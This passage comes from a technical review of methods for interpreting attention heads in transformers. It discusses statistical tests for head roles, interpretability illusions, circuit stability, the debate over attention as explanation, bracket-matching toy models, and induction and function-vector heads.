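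None of these remedies affects which results researchers choose to show. Larger samples reduce the error in each score, but the scores shown are still selected. Readers need the results for all heads or, if that isn't possible, for a random sample.

*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) scores all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on how strongly they attend to an earlier copy of the current token, compared with a baseline. Four heads score above 30, and the other 140 score at or below 1. Readers can see from these scores that the role is both very distinct and very rare. Further controls ruled out one of the four because it attends to earlier text in general.

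### One score and one test for every role

Pande and colleagues tried to replace the varying rules for labeling BERT's heads with a single score and a statistical test. They start from the attention sieve, the set of tokens that a head with a given role should attend to from a given position. In "She fed the cat", the sieve for the direct-object role at "cat" contains only "fed". The local sieve contains all tokens within, say, two places of the given position, the delimiter sieve contains CLS and SEP, and the block sieve contains the tokens of the same sentence.

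The sieve bias of head *h* for role *f*, at token *t* of input *I*, is the average attention to tokens in the sieve divided by the average attention to all tokens:

$$\beta_h^f(t, I) = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \alpha_h(t, s)}{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t' \in I} \alpha_h(t, t')}$$

Here *S* is the sieve, and the vertical bars stand for the number of tokens. Since the attention weights sum to 1, the denominator is 1 divided by the length of the input. In the example from the first section, "cat" gives "fed" a weight of 0.83 in a four-token input, so the sieve bias is 0.83 / 0.25, or about 3.3. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1.

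The team assign a role to a head if its mean sieve bias is significantly greater than a threshold of 3. With *N* inputs, a sample mean of $\bar\beta$ and a standard deviation of *s*, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\bar\beta - 3}{s/\sqrt{N}}$$

and the head passes if the one-tailed p-value is below 0.05. They introduced the test because a head's scores can vary widely between inputs, and a few very high ones can lift the average. They show a head whose average is above 3 but which fails the test. To illustrate with invented numbers, an average of 3.2 over 1,000 inputs with a standard deviation of 5.8 gives z = 1.09 and p = 0.14. A true mean of 3 or less could easily have produced that average, so the head doesn't get the role.

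Pande and colleagues trained their own BERT-base, fine-tuned a copy for each of four GLUE tasks, and scored all the heads on 1,000 inputs per task. On average, 73% of heads had the delimiter role and only 9% had no role. Many heads had several roles. In the copy fine-tuned on QNLI, one head in layer 7 had eight of the nine roles that the team distinguished after splitting the broad ones. Heads with many roles were most common in layers 5 to 9, except in the QQP model, where they were more common in the early layers. Like earlier studies, the team found that syntactic heads were most common in the middle layers, mainly layers 6 to 8, but most of these heads also had other roles.

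These overlaps may reflect a single positional pattern rather than several functions in one head. Between 42% and 89% of the syntactic heads, depending on the task, were also local. The object heads overlapped with heads that attend to preceding tokens, and the subject heads with heads that attend to following tokens. English usually puts the verb before its object and after its subject, so a head that always attended one or two tokens back could be classified as both local and syntactic. The sieve bias compares a head with evenly spread attention, not with a positional baseline, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

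The threshold of 3 is also lower than it sounds. In a 40-token input, a head reaches it by giving a one-token sieve only 7.5% of its attention, wherever the rest goes. For block heads, by contrast, the threshold seems impossible to reach. If a head attends only within the current sentence, its average score over the tokens of a two-sentence input is about 2, however long the sentences are. Pande and colleagues still report block heads, so they must have combined the scores in a way the paper doesn't describe.

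The statistical test gave the same verdict as simply checking whether the average score exceeds 3 at least 98.2% of the time. Only 1.8% of the p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95, and the average is always above 3 when the p-value is below 0.05 and always below 3 when it is above 0.95. The choice of threshold therefore matters far more than the test. The team chose 3 partly by looking at the same data, where the mean score was about 2.8, and rounding up. They present no results for a threshold of 2 or 4.

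The paper mentions no correction for multiple tests, although it ran 2,304 of them (four roles, four tasks and 144 heads). If every true mean were exactly 3, about 115 would pass by chance. But most p-values were close to 0 or 1, which implies that few heads were near the threshold, so the number of false positives is probably much smaller. The omission is a gap in a paper that argues for statistical rigor, but it probably doesn't affect the main results.

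Even a corrected p-value would establish only that a head attends to certain tokens more than the threshold requires, on this kind of text. It would not show why the head does so, or whether the model uses the information. Stronger evidence can also leave a head's role unclear. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads that the chat model Qwen2.5-7B needs for adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the leading head's normal output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablation, but the head apparently carries something broader about the prompt than the instruction to add or subtract. When Quirke copied its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.21. It rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts required the same operation.

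### One neuron, several concepts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much an interpretation can depend on the dataset. They studied neurons rather than attention heads, using "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector at the CLS token. Each neuron therefore has a single value for each sentence. Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the sentences that give it the highest values and looking for what they share.

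Neuron 221's top sentences from Quora questions are about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia are about historical events and begin with a date, and those from novels describe people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each list on its own would support a confident label, but the three labels would be unrelated.

To find out how common this is, the team used 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. So the patterns are mostly real properties of the sentences. However, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the datasets.

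The team also tried random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers. The top sentences for these directions shared a pattern in 82% of cases, as often as those for neurons. Random directions serve as a control, much like a network with random weights. A readable list of top sentences is no evidence that a neuron has a special meaning if any direction produces one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close together and on the same topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences come from a different neighborhood in each dataset. Differences among annotators also contributed, because some were much more likely than others to see patterns.

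Some directions in BERT are more stable across datasets. Researchers checked whether the frequency of common words rises or falls steadily with a neuron's value. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets, which is a small share but more than chance would produce. Someone who tested only one dataset could not tell which pairs would show the pattern in all four.

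The reasoning that the experiment undermines is also common in research on attention heads, though the experiment doesn't show that heads have the same geometry. Researchers see a consistent pattern on one kind of text and name the head after it, but some heads, like the Llama 2 head that is active on code, behave differently on other text. Accuracy scores are safer than lists of top examples because they include a head's failures, but they apply only to the kind of text tested, which for many of the BERT results is newspaper prose. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, and the object heads that Limisiewicz and colleagues chose using parliamentary proceedings passed such a test.

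### Averages that hide mixed effects

A head can also behave differently on different kinds of input within a single dataset. Suppose a head has a sieve bias of 0.5 on 80% of inputs and 15 on the rest. Its mean is 3.4, and with 1,000 inputs it passes the test that Pande and colleagues use (z = 2.18, p = 0.015). Because the test assesses the mean rather than typical behavior, the head would get the role even though it gives the relevant tokens less than an even share of its attention on 80% of inputs.

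Averages over interventions have the same weakness. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a case from the indirect-object task, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A feature in the attention output was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", but on average it appeared to matter for the whole task. In another case, researchers added a vector to a model's internal state to steer its answers. The average effect grew smoothly with the strength of the vector, but a substantial fraction of the examples moved the opposite way.

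The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. A large variance can mean that the data need splitting, but it doesn't show where. The note also points out that trying one split after another until the result looks clean is another form of selection.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, apply similar reasoning to circuits. Their units are edges, which are connections from one component's output to another's input and often begin or end at an attention head. The importance of edge *e* on an input *x* is the change in the model's output when the edge carries what it would carry on an altered input $x'$:

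$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

*Y* measures the output, such as the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, and $M_e$ is what the edge carries. Researchers average each edge's score over a sample of prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages. The resulting circuit is an estimate, so another sample might give a different one.

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across inputs was typically about half the mean. Most researchers use a faster approximation based on gradients, for which the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Over 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean leaves an error of only 5% in the average. But even a small error can change which edges make the cutoff for a circuit, because edges with similar averages can swap places when the sample changes slightly.

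To measure this, the team bootstrapped each dataset, drawing prompts from it with replacement to make 100 samples, and used each sample to search for a circuit. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 have an index of 0.54. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.56. With newly generated datasets, the index was 0.79.

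Changing the method could have a larger effect. In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the team looked for the circuit that completes a range of years with a later year. One group of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges, and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits were about equally good, since each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, but they shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). If a paper had reported only one of these circuits, its readers would not have learned about the other.

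The figures for some other tasks are weaker evidence because the circuits described the model poorly to begin with. In the same Llama model, the circuits for the indirect-object task and for subject–verb agreement disagreed with the full model on roughly 70% to 80% of inputs, and it is unsurprising that such poor descriptions vary. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that the index treats all edges alike, so it could miss a stable core when only minor edges change. They recommend that researchers report the overlap between bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

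Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that a better approximation removes some of the instability. The usual method averages the gradient at several steps between the altered and the original input, giving each step equal weight. Their method weights each step by how much the edge's value changes there. Circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more. They also argue that the extreme scores of some circuits on single prompts are mostly harmless, because the usual score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect and can become very large when the full model's effect is small.

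When Wu and colleagues searched for the circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small separately for each prompt, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between them. Averaging over all the prompts would therefore blend two mechanisms into one circuit, and a larger sample of the same prompts would estimate that blend more precisely without separating the mechanisms. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways. Researchers who claim that a head belongs to "the agreement circuit" should at least specify the templates they used to find it.

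## Attention maps in models whose computation is known

A head that passes a test on fresh data reliably attends to certain words, but its map may not reveal what the model computes. This is hard to check in BERT because nobody knows how BERT should arrive at its answers. Some researchers have therefore altered the attention weights of trained models to see whether the answers change. Others have trained small transformers on artificial tasks with a known solution, then checked whether the maps resemble it.

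### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument began with BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector for each word. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied these networks. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a classifier makes its prediction from that average. There are no further attention layers, so the weights seem to show directly which words decided the outcome.

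The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions. Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in the output when they deleted the word. Agreement was modest. They measured it with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Between attention and gradients, τ averaged about 0.35 on single sentences from film reviews and about 0.44 on full reviews. In a simpler model whose word vectors ignore neighboring words, the averages were about 0.60 and 0.67.

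Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights but left the word vectors alone. For each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones while moving the predicted probability by no more than 0.01, and they often found such weights. On one negative review, the trained model attended strongly to "waste", but attending to "was" instead gave practically the same prediction. Changing the weights did change the predictions for patients with diabetes, perhaps because a few words in their notes are enough to determine the prediction. Jain and Wallace advised against using attention maps to point out the words "responsible for" an output.

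The swap from "waste" to "was" is less strange than it sounds, because a BiLSTM's vector for "was" also contains information from the surrounding words. The classifier may therefore be able to recognize a negative review from many different vectors. The closer agreement in the model without context fits this explanation. Heads in the later layers of a transformer call for the same caution, because they also attend to vectors that contain information from other words.

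Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's results do not make the learned weights uninformative. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

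They ran their own tests on LSTM classifiers, starting with models that had to weight all words equally. On two datasets of news topics, equal weighting lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets, reasoning that attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it.

Next, they trained whole models to reach the usual predictions with unusual attention, using the loss

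$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the difference between the predictions of the new model *a* and an ordinary model *b*. The second rewards the new model for attention weights that differ from the ordinary model's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. One set of parameters now had to produce the weights for every text, which is much harder than choosing them text by text. Training still often produced a model with similar predictions and different weights. On full film reviews, one adversarial model had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model. The average divergence between their weights was 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

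Wiegreffe and Pinter then passed the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, so it relies on the weights to identify the important words. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
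| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, so they do pick out useful words. On film reviews, the adversarial weights were worse than no guidance at all. (Anemia is an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter put down to a handful of telltale words and to adversarial weights that differed less from the ordinary ones.)

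But Jain and Wallace's main point also holds. Two models classify reviews equally well, but the map highlights useful words in only one of them, so accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of map a model has. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants attention to give one faithful explanation of a prediction. Kadem and Zheng see the dispute as one reason researchers moved from looking at maps to intervening on heads.

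### Large weights on short vectors

Elhage and colleagues scale the weights in their maps by the length of the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, tested a similar measure on BERT, starting from this form of a head's output:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the input vector at position *j*, and $f(x_j)$ is what the head would write if it attended only to that position. The contribution of *j* is the product $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, and its length, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, measures how much *j* adds to the output. Suppose a head at "cat" divides its attention between two tokens (the numbers are invented):

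| Token | Weight | $f(x)$ | Length of $f(x)$ | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| fed | 0.1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.50 |

The map would show a head fixed on SEP. Yet the output is (0.39, 0.40), and nearly all of it comes from "fed".

Similarly, in BERT-base, heavy attention to SEP tends to go with short vectors. On the Wikipedia passages from *What Does BERT Look At?*, the weight on SEP and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, which supports the reading of attention to SEP as a no-op. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Their vector lengths also varied by just 22% around the average for a head, so a word that gets ten times the weight of another usually contributes more. Maps are therefore least reliable for special tokens and punctuation, although in one head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

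BERT also discounts common words in a way that attention maps don't show. Rarer words tend to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but attention weights hardly depend on word frequency (0.06).

Attention maps in translation models can be checked against human answers, because annotators can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. Earlier studies had found that attention weights in transformers gave noisy alignments. Kobayashi and colleagues extracted more accurate alignments from the lengths of the attention-weighted vectors, so some of the apparent noise came from ignoring the vectors.

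Vector lengths can also mislead. If one token contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (−3, 0), both look influential, but they sum to zero. A transformer can use this kind of cancellation to keep track of brackets.

### Balanced brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* examines transformers trained on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. In a bounded Dyck language, nesting can't exceed a fixed depth. The model reads the brackets from left to right and predicts the next one. An opening bracket can be of any type, but a closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. After "([]", for example, the only valid closing bracket is ")".

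The textbook solution to bracket matching uses a stack, a list that changes only at the top. The program adds each opening bracket to the top and removes the top one at each closing bracket, so the top item is always the next one to match. A transformer could do the equivalent with a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier research had reported such stack-like attention maps and shown mathematically how a transformer could use them.

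The paper proves that the task doesn't require them. It considers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer then has to satisfy a balance condition. For any matching pair, and for the query *q* of any closing bracket that attends to the pair while other brackets are still open,

$$q \cdot k_{\text{open}} - q \cdot k_{\text{close}} = a$$

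where *a* may differ from one kind of pair to another but can't depend on *q*. The softmax turns this constant difference into a constant ratio, so the opening bracket always gets $e^a$ times the weight of its partner. If the opening bracket has the value vector *b* and the closing one has $-e^a b$, their contributions cancel exactly, and only unmatched brackets affect the output.

A model that predicts perfectly at every length must satisfy the condition, because inserting more copies of a matching pair into a sequence doesn't change the correct answer. If each pair left even a small remainder in the head's output, the remainders would add up and eventually swamp the information about the unmatched bracket. For models that are only nearly optimal on sequences of length *N*, the paper proves an upper bound on the remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*.

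The condition fixes the difference between two scores but leaves the scores themselves largely free. A head can put most of its weight on pairs that have already closed, or spread it evenly. In the even case *a* is 0, and a model reading "([]" gives a weight of 0.25 to the start token and to each bracket. Let the start token have the value 0, "(" the value *u*, "[" the value *w* and "]" the value −*w*. The weighted sum is

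$$0.25\,(0 + u + w - w) = 0.25\,u$$

from which the feed-forward network can tell that "(" is still open. The map is completely uniform, and the computation is correct. Multiplying the weights by vector lengths wouldn't help a reader much either, because "[" and "]" have long contributions that cancel.

The sufficiency proof relies on an unusually deep feed-forward network, and training might never produce a solution that is possible in theory. So the researchers trained models with two layers and one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of four. These models all predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy on sequences like those in training, but most of their attention maps were not stack-like. Models whose attention was fixed to be uniform exceeded 99% accuracy.

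The researchers trained the same architecture from 40 seeds and summed the squared differences between the models' attention maps on one 16-bracket sequence. The average difference between two models was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random maps. Constraining the first layer as in the theorem reduced the average to 0.24, so restricting the design can make the maps much more consistent.

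The comparison with random maps makes the disagreement look larger than it may be. If two models attend fully to different tokens at one position, that position adds 2 to the total, so an average of 2.20 could come from maps that agree almost everywhere. The printed maps look very different, but a score for how often each model attends to the last unmatched bracket would have been more informative.

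The balance condition was a better guide to what the models had learned. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, accuracy was far from perfect, so the models had not learned the exact procedure. Among models with the constrained first layer, those whose matching pairs canceled less completely did worse on long sequences. The researchers then added a penalty whenever putting balanced brackets in front of a sequence changed the model's predictions. The penalty brought the models closer to the balance condition and improved their accuracy on long sequences.

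Some readable maps also explained nothing about the model's computation. The researchers trained transformers to copy their input, which doesn't require moving information between positions because the residual stream already carries each token to the output. In one four-layer model with over 96% accuracy, one layer attended to closing brackets and another avoided one type of bracket. Both patterns are easy to describe but irrelevant to copying. In another such model, some maps showed tokens attending to themselves, which does fit the task. A reader who didn't know the task could not have told which maps were informative.

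In other tasks, too, the attention map does not by itself show how the model computes its answer. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, and earlier work had argued that models with uniform attention and models with learned attention solve it in different ways. *On The Geometry and Topology of Representations* analyzes whole groups of neurons and finds that both use the same algorithm. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes models that infer a hidden cause from its effects, using attention that ignores what the tokens are. The token vectors carry the evidence, and attention averages them, so effects that point to the same value reinforce each other and conflicting ones cancel out.

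### Several hidden factors and several heads

The bracket models had one head per layer. A model with more heads can also divide a computation among them, and *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) investigates how. In a language model, a head's map might look unreadable because the head does several jobs, because it shares a job with other heads, or because the researcher split the model into the wrong parts. Nobody can tell which without knowing what the model computes, so the paper uses data for which theory specifies the computation.

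The data are sequences produced by several hidden factors that change independently. Two such factors are like two machines, each moving between a few internal states, with every token giving a clue about both. To predict the next token, a model has to keep a separate estimate of each machine's state and update it as tokens arrive. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when the factors are independent, transformers store each estimate in its own subspace, a set of directions at right angles to those used for the others. This takes fewer dimensions than representing every combination, since three factors with three states each have 27 joint combinations but only nine individual states. When noise or dependencies link the factors, the models gradually use more dimensions.

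*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* finds that a model that stores its estimates separately need not assign a head to each. A head may specialize in one factor, share one factor with other heads, or contribute to several factors at once. Which of these happens depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the process that generates the data. The spectrum determines how the influence of earlier tokens fades.

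The reason for this freedom is that the heads add their outputs together. The correct update for a factor fixes the total that all heads must write into its subspace, but not how much each head supplies. The paper's measure, effective subspace attention, therefore combines each head's attention weights with what its value and output matrices transmit to a given subspace. In a simple case, where head *h* multiplies the information about factor *f* by a single number $c_{h,f}$, the combined weight from position *i* to position *j* would be

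$$\sum_h c_{h,f}\,\alpha^h_{ij}$$

This invented example has two heads and two factors. With each step back, a token's influence should halve for factor A, and should halve and change sign for factor B.

| | Oldest token | Middle token | Latest token | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention weight | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Head 2, attention weight | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
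| Combined weight for A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | | |
| Combined weight for B | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.40 | | |

Neither head's map shows halving or a change of sign, but the heads' combined weights follow both rules exactly. Head 1 gives no attention to the middle token, although that token matters for both factors. No single head with one multiplier could produce the weights for factor B, because attention weights are never negative and B requires both positive and negative weights. Many combinations of maps and multipliers would implement a given pair of rules equally well, so a researcher who knew the computation couldn't deduce the maps from it.

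In the trained models, too, individual heads can look uninterpretable while their combined output carries out the update that theory predicts. Factors can therefore be separate in the residual stream without being handled by separate heads. Calculating the measure requires knowing which subspace belongs to which factor. Theory supplies that knowledge for artificial sequences, but we don't have it for natural language.

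Some known computations constrain the attention maps more tightly. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) also trained transformers on sequences from known hidden processes. They started from the equations for optimal prediction, adjusted them for what attention can compute, and derived both the attention pattern and the vectors the heads write, so in that setting the map does reflect the computation.

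### Do toy models resemble language models?

These results may not apply to language models, because brackets and artificial sequences are not language. Training on varied text might favor readable heads even if unreadable solutions exist. The bracket study notes that its theorems concern which solutions are possible, and that readable maps can still emerge. BERT's object heads, for example, remain readable across different collections of text.

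Evidence from language models also supports a link between readable maps and function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched Pythia models for the circuits that copy repeated text, with a separate search for each frequency band of inputs. The circuits differed in structure but shared a core. In the one-billion-parameter model, every head with an induction pattern belonged to that core, and in a smaller model seven of eight did. A researcher who picked heads by their maps would have found important parts of the mechanism.

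The toy results can't be used to estimate how many attention maps in a language model are misleading, because a model with one head per layer and 50 dimensions is too different from one with hundreds of heads. But it isn't clear that heads in the larger model are easier to read, since more heads and layers offer more ways to divide a computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's attention matrices into smaller components and finds that most of these components have weights in every head of their layer, though the paper calls this only weak evidence that heads share computations.

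Whatever the answer for language models, counterexamples rule out two general inferences from attention maps. The copying models show that a readable map doesn't guarantee that the model uses the pattern. BERT's FrameNet heads suggest that this also happens outside toy tasks, since researchers could disable them without lowering accuracy. An unreadable map doesn't mean that a head does nothing, because even uniform attention can solve the bracket task.

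Maps can still be strong evidence of where a head reads, as they are for head 8-10 and direct objects. The absence of a pattern is much weaker evidence, especially when several heads contribute to the same subspace, so the share of BERT's heads with recognizable maps is not an estimate of the share that are useful.

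## Head roles tested by intervention in GPT-style models

Researchers who study GPT-style models have made claims about heads' roles that go well beyond where a head attends. The best of these specify what a head reads, what it writes and which later component uses the result, so other researchers can test each step by changing it. A head's output is also easier to interpret in these models, because everything in the residual stream eventually feeds into a prediction of the next token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

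### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

The best-known role is that of induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues named and described in a small transformer with two layers of heads and no feed-forward networks. Induction heads continue a sequence of the form "A B … A" with B. For example, after "Ann Lee fed the cat. Then Ann", an induction head makes "Lee" more likely, even if the name never occurred in the training data.

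The head has to find "Lee" starting from "Ann", although the two words have nothing in common except that one followed the other. It can do this only with the help of a head in an earlier layer:

1. At "Lee", a previous-token head attends one place back and adds information about "Ann" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "Ann", the induction head's query matches positions whose previous token was "Ann". The key at "Lee" now contains that information, so most of the attention goes to "Lee".
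3. The induction head's value and output matrices copy "Lee" and raise its logit.

The second step follows from the formula for attention scores. Let $x_j$ be the vector of the token at position *j*, and let the matrix *P* stand for what the previous-token head does to the vector it copies. The residual stream at *j* is then roughly $x_j + P x_{j-1}$, and the induction head's score from position *i* to position *j* is

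$$q_i \cdot k_j = q_i \cdot W_K x_j + q_i \cdot W_K P x_{j-1}$$

The first term depends on the token at *j* and the second on the token before it. In an induction head, the second term is large when the tokens at *i* and *j* − 1 are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's key. A one-layer model can't do this. The mechanism needs the previous-token head, yet that head's attention map is a plain diagonal. When Kovaleva and colleagues sorted BERT's attention maps, they expected maps of this type to carry little linguistic information.

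Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where the model can't rely on grammar or familiar phrases, and the heads still attended to the right positions. They also examined the matrices directly and found that in every induction head, the second term favored identical tokens and the output matrix favored copying. They considered whether this test was circular, since they had chosen the heads partly for their strong K-composition, but argued that a strong connection could just as well have lowered the score for identical tokens. Their argument is fair, though it rests on a single small model.

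### What the evidence covers at each model size

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior instead of by analyzing their matrices, so the definition works for models of any size. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

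Later studies often score only the attention. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ followed by a copy $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. A head's induction score is its average attention from each copied token to the token that followed the original:

$$S = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha(r'_i, r_{i+1})$$

A score of 1 means that all the attention goes to the predicted token. Because the tokens are random, grammar cannot explain a high score, but distance could, since the predicted token is always 49 places back. A head that attended 49 places back on any text would also score 1. Such a head is implausible, but testing with repeats of varying lengths would rule it out.

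Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads cause in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the gap between the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, and tracked it through the training of 34 models. In models with more than one layer, the gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed during the same period. Neither change happened to any great extent in one-layer models.

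This is only a correlation, and some third development could explain both changes. For example, the models might have been learning to combine layers in general. So the team altered the architecture to let each head blend the key at one position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(a)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(a))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(a)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The blend gives the head information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. With this change, in-context learning developed even in one-layer models and developed earlier in deeper ones.

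The team also removed heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning disappeared along with the induction heads. They ran no ablations on their large models. Their own grading of the evidence, for models of one to six layers and for models of up to 13 billion parameters, reflects this:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
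|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the paper gives examples of heads that meet the definition and also do something more abstract. One head in a 40-layer model attends from a word in a German sentence to the word that comes next in the English and French versions. Another finds earlier lines with the same pattern, such as a month followed by an animal, and puts about 65% of its attention on the right ones. The team call these examples anecdotal. They show that the same head can copy literally and match loosely, but not how many heads do both.

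Later ablations used somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads in three models while they learned to predict artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence that the models rely on induction heads for this task, where looking up earlier repetitions is an obvious strategy.

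### Induction heads or function-vector heads

In-context learning usually means that a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, after "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", it should continue with "late". Literal copying can't produce "late" because the word isn't in the prompt, but many researchers credited induction heads with this kind of learning too.

Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. To find such heads, they first average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. They then shuffle the answers in the examples ("hot: short, tall: cold"), so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the average output. The head's score is the resulting change in the model's output for the correct answer *y*:

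$$S_{FV}(h) = f(\tilde p \mid h := \bar h)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $\bar h$ is the average output. A high score means that the head's output alone can restore some of what the shuffled examples no longer convey.

One study scored the heads of 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, as induction heads and as function-vector heads, and took the top 2% on each measure. In seven models the two sets had no head in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. These figures are not decisive because the sets are small. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about three heads, so an overlap of zero is unremarkable. In the models with 1,024 heads, 2% is about 20 heads, so an overlap of 5% to 15% is one to three heads. Function-vector heads also tended to have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile.

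Because of this correlation, removing the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt did not account for this overlap, removing either type lowered accuracy on tasks taught by example, but removing function-vector heads lowered it more. When they removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as much as after removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

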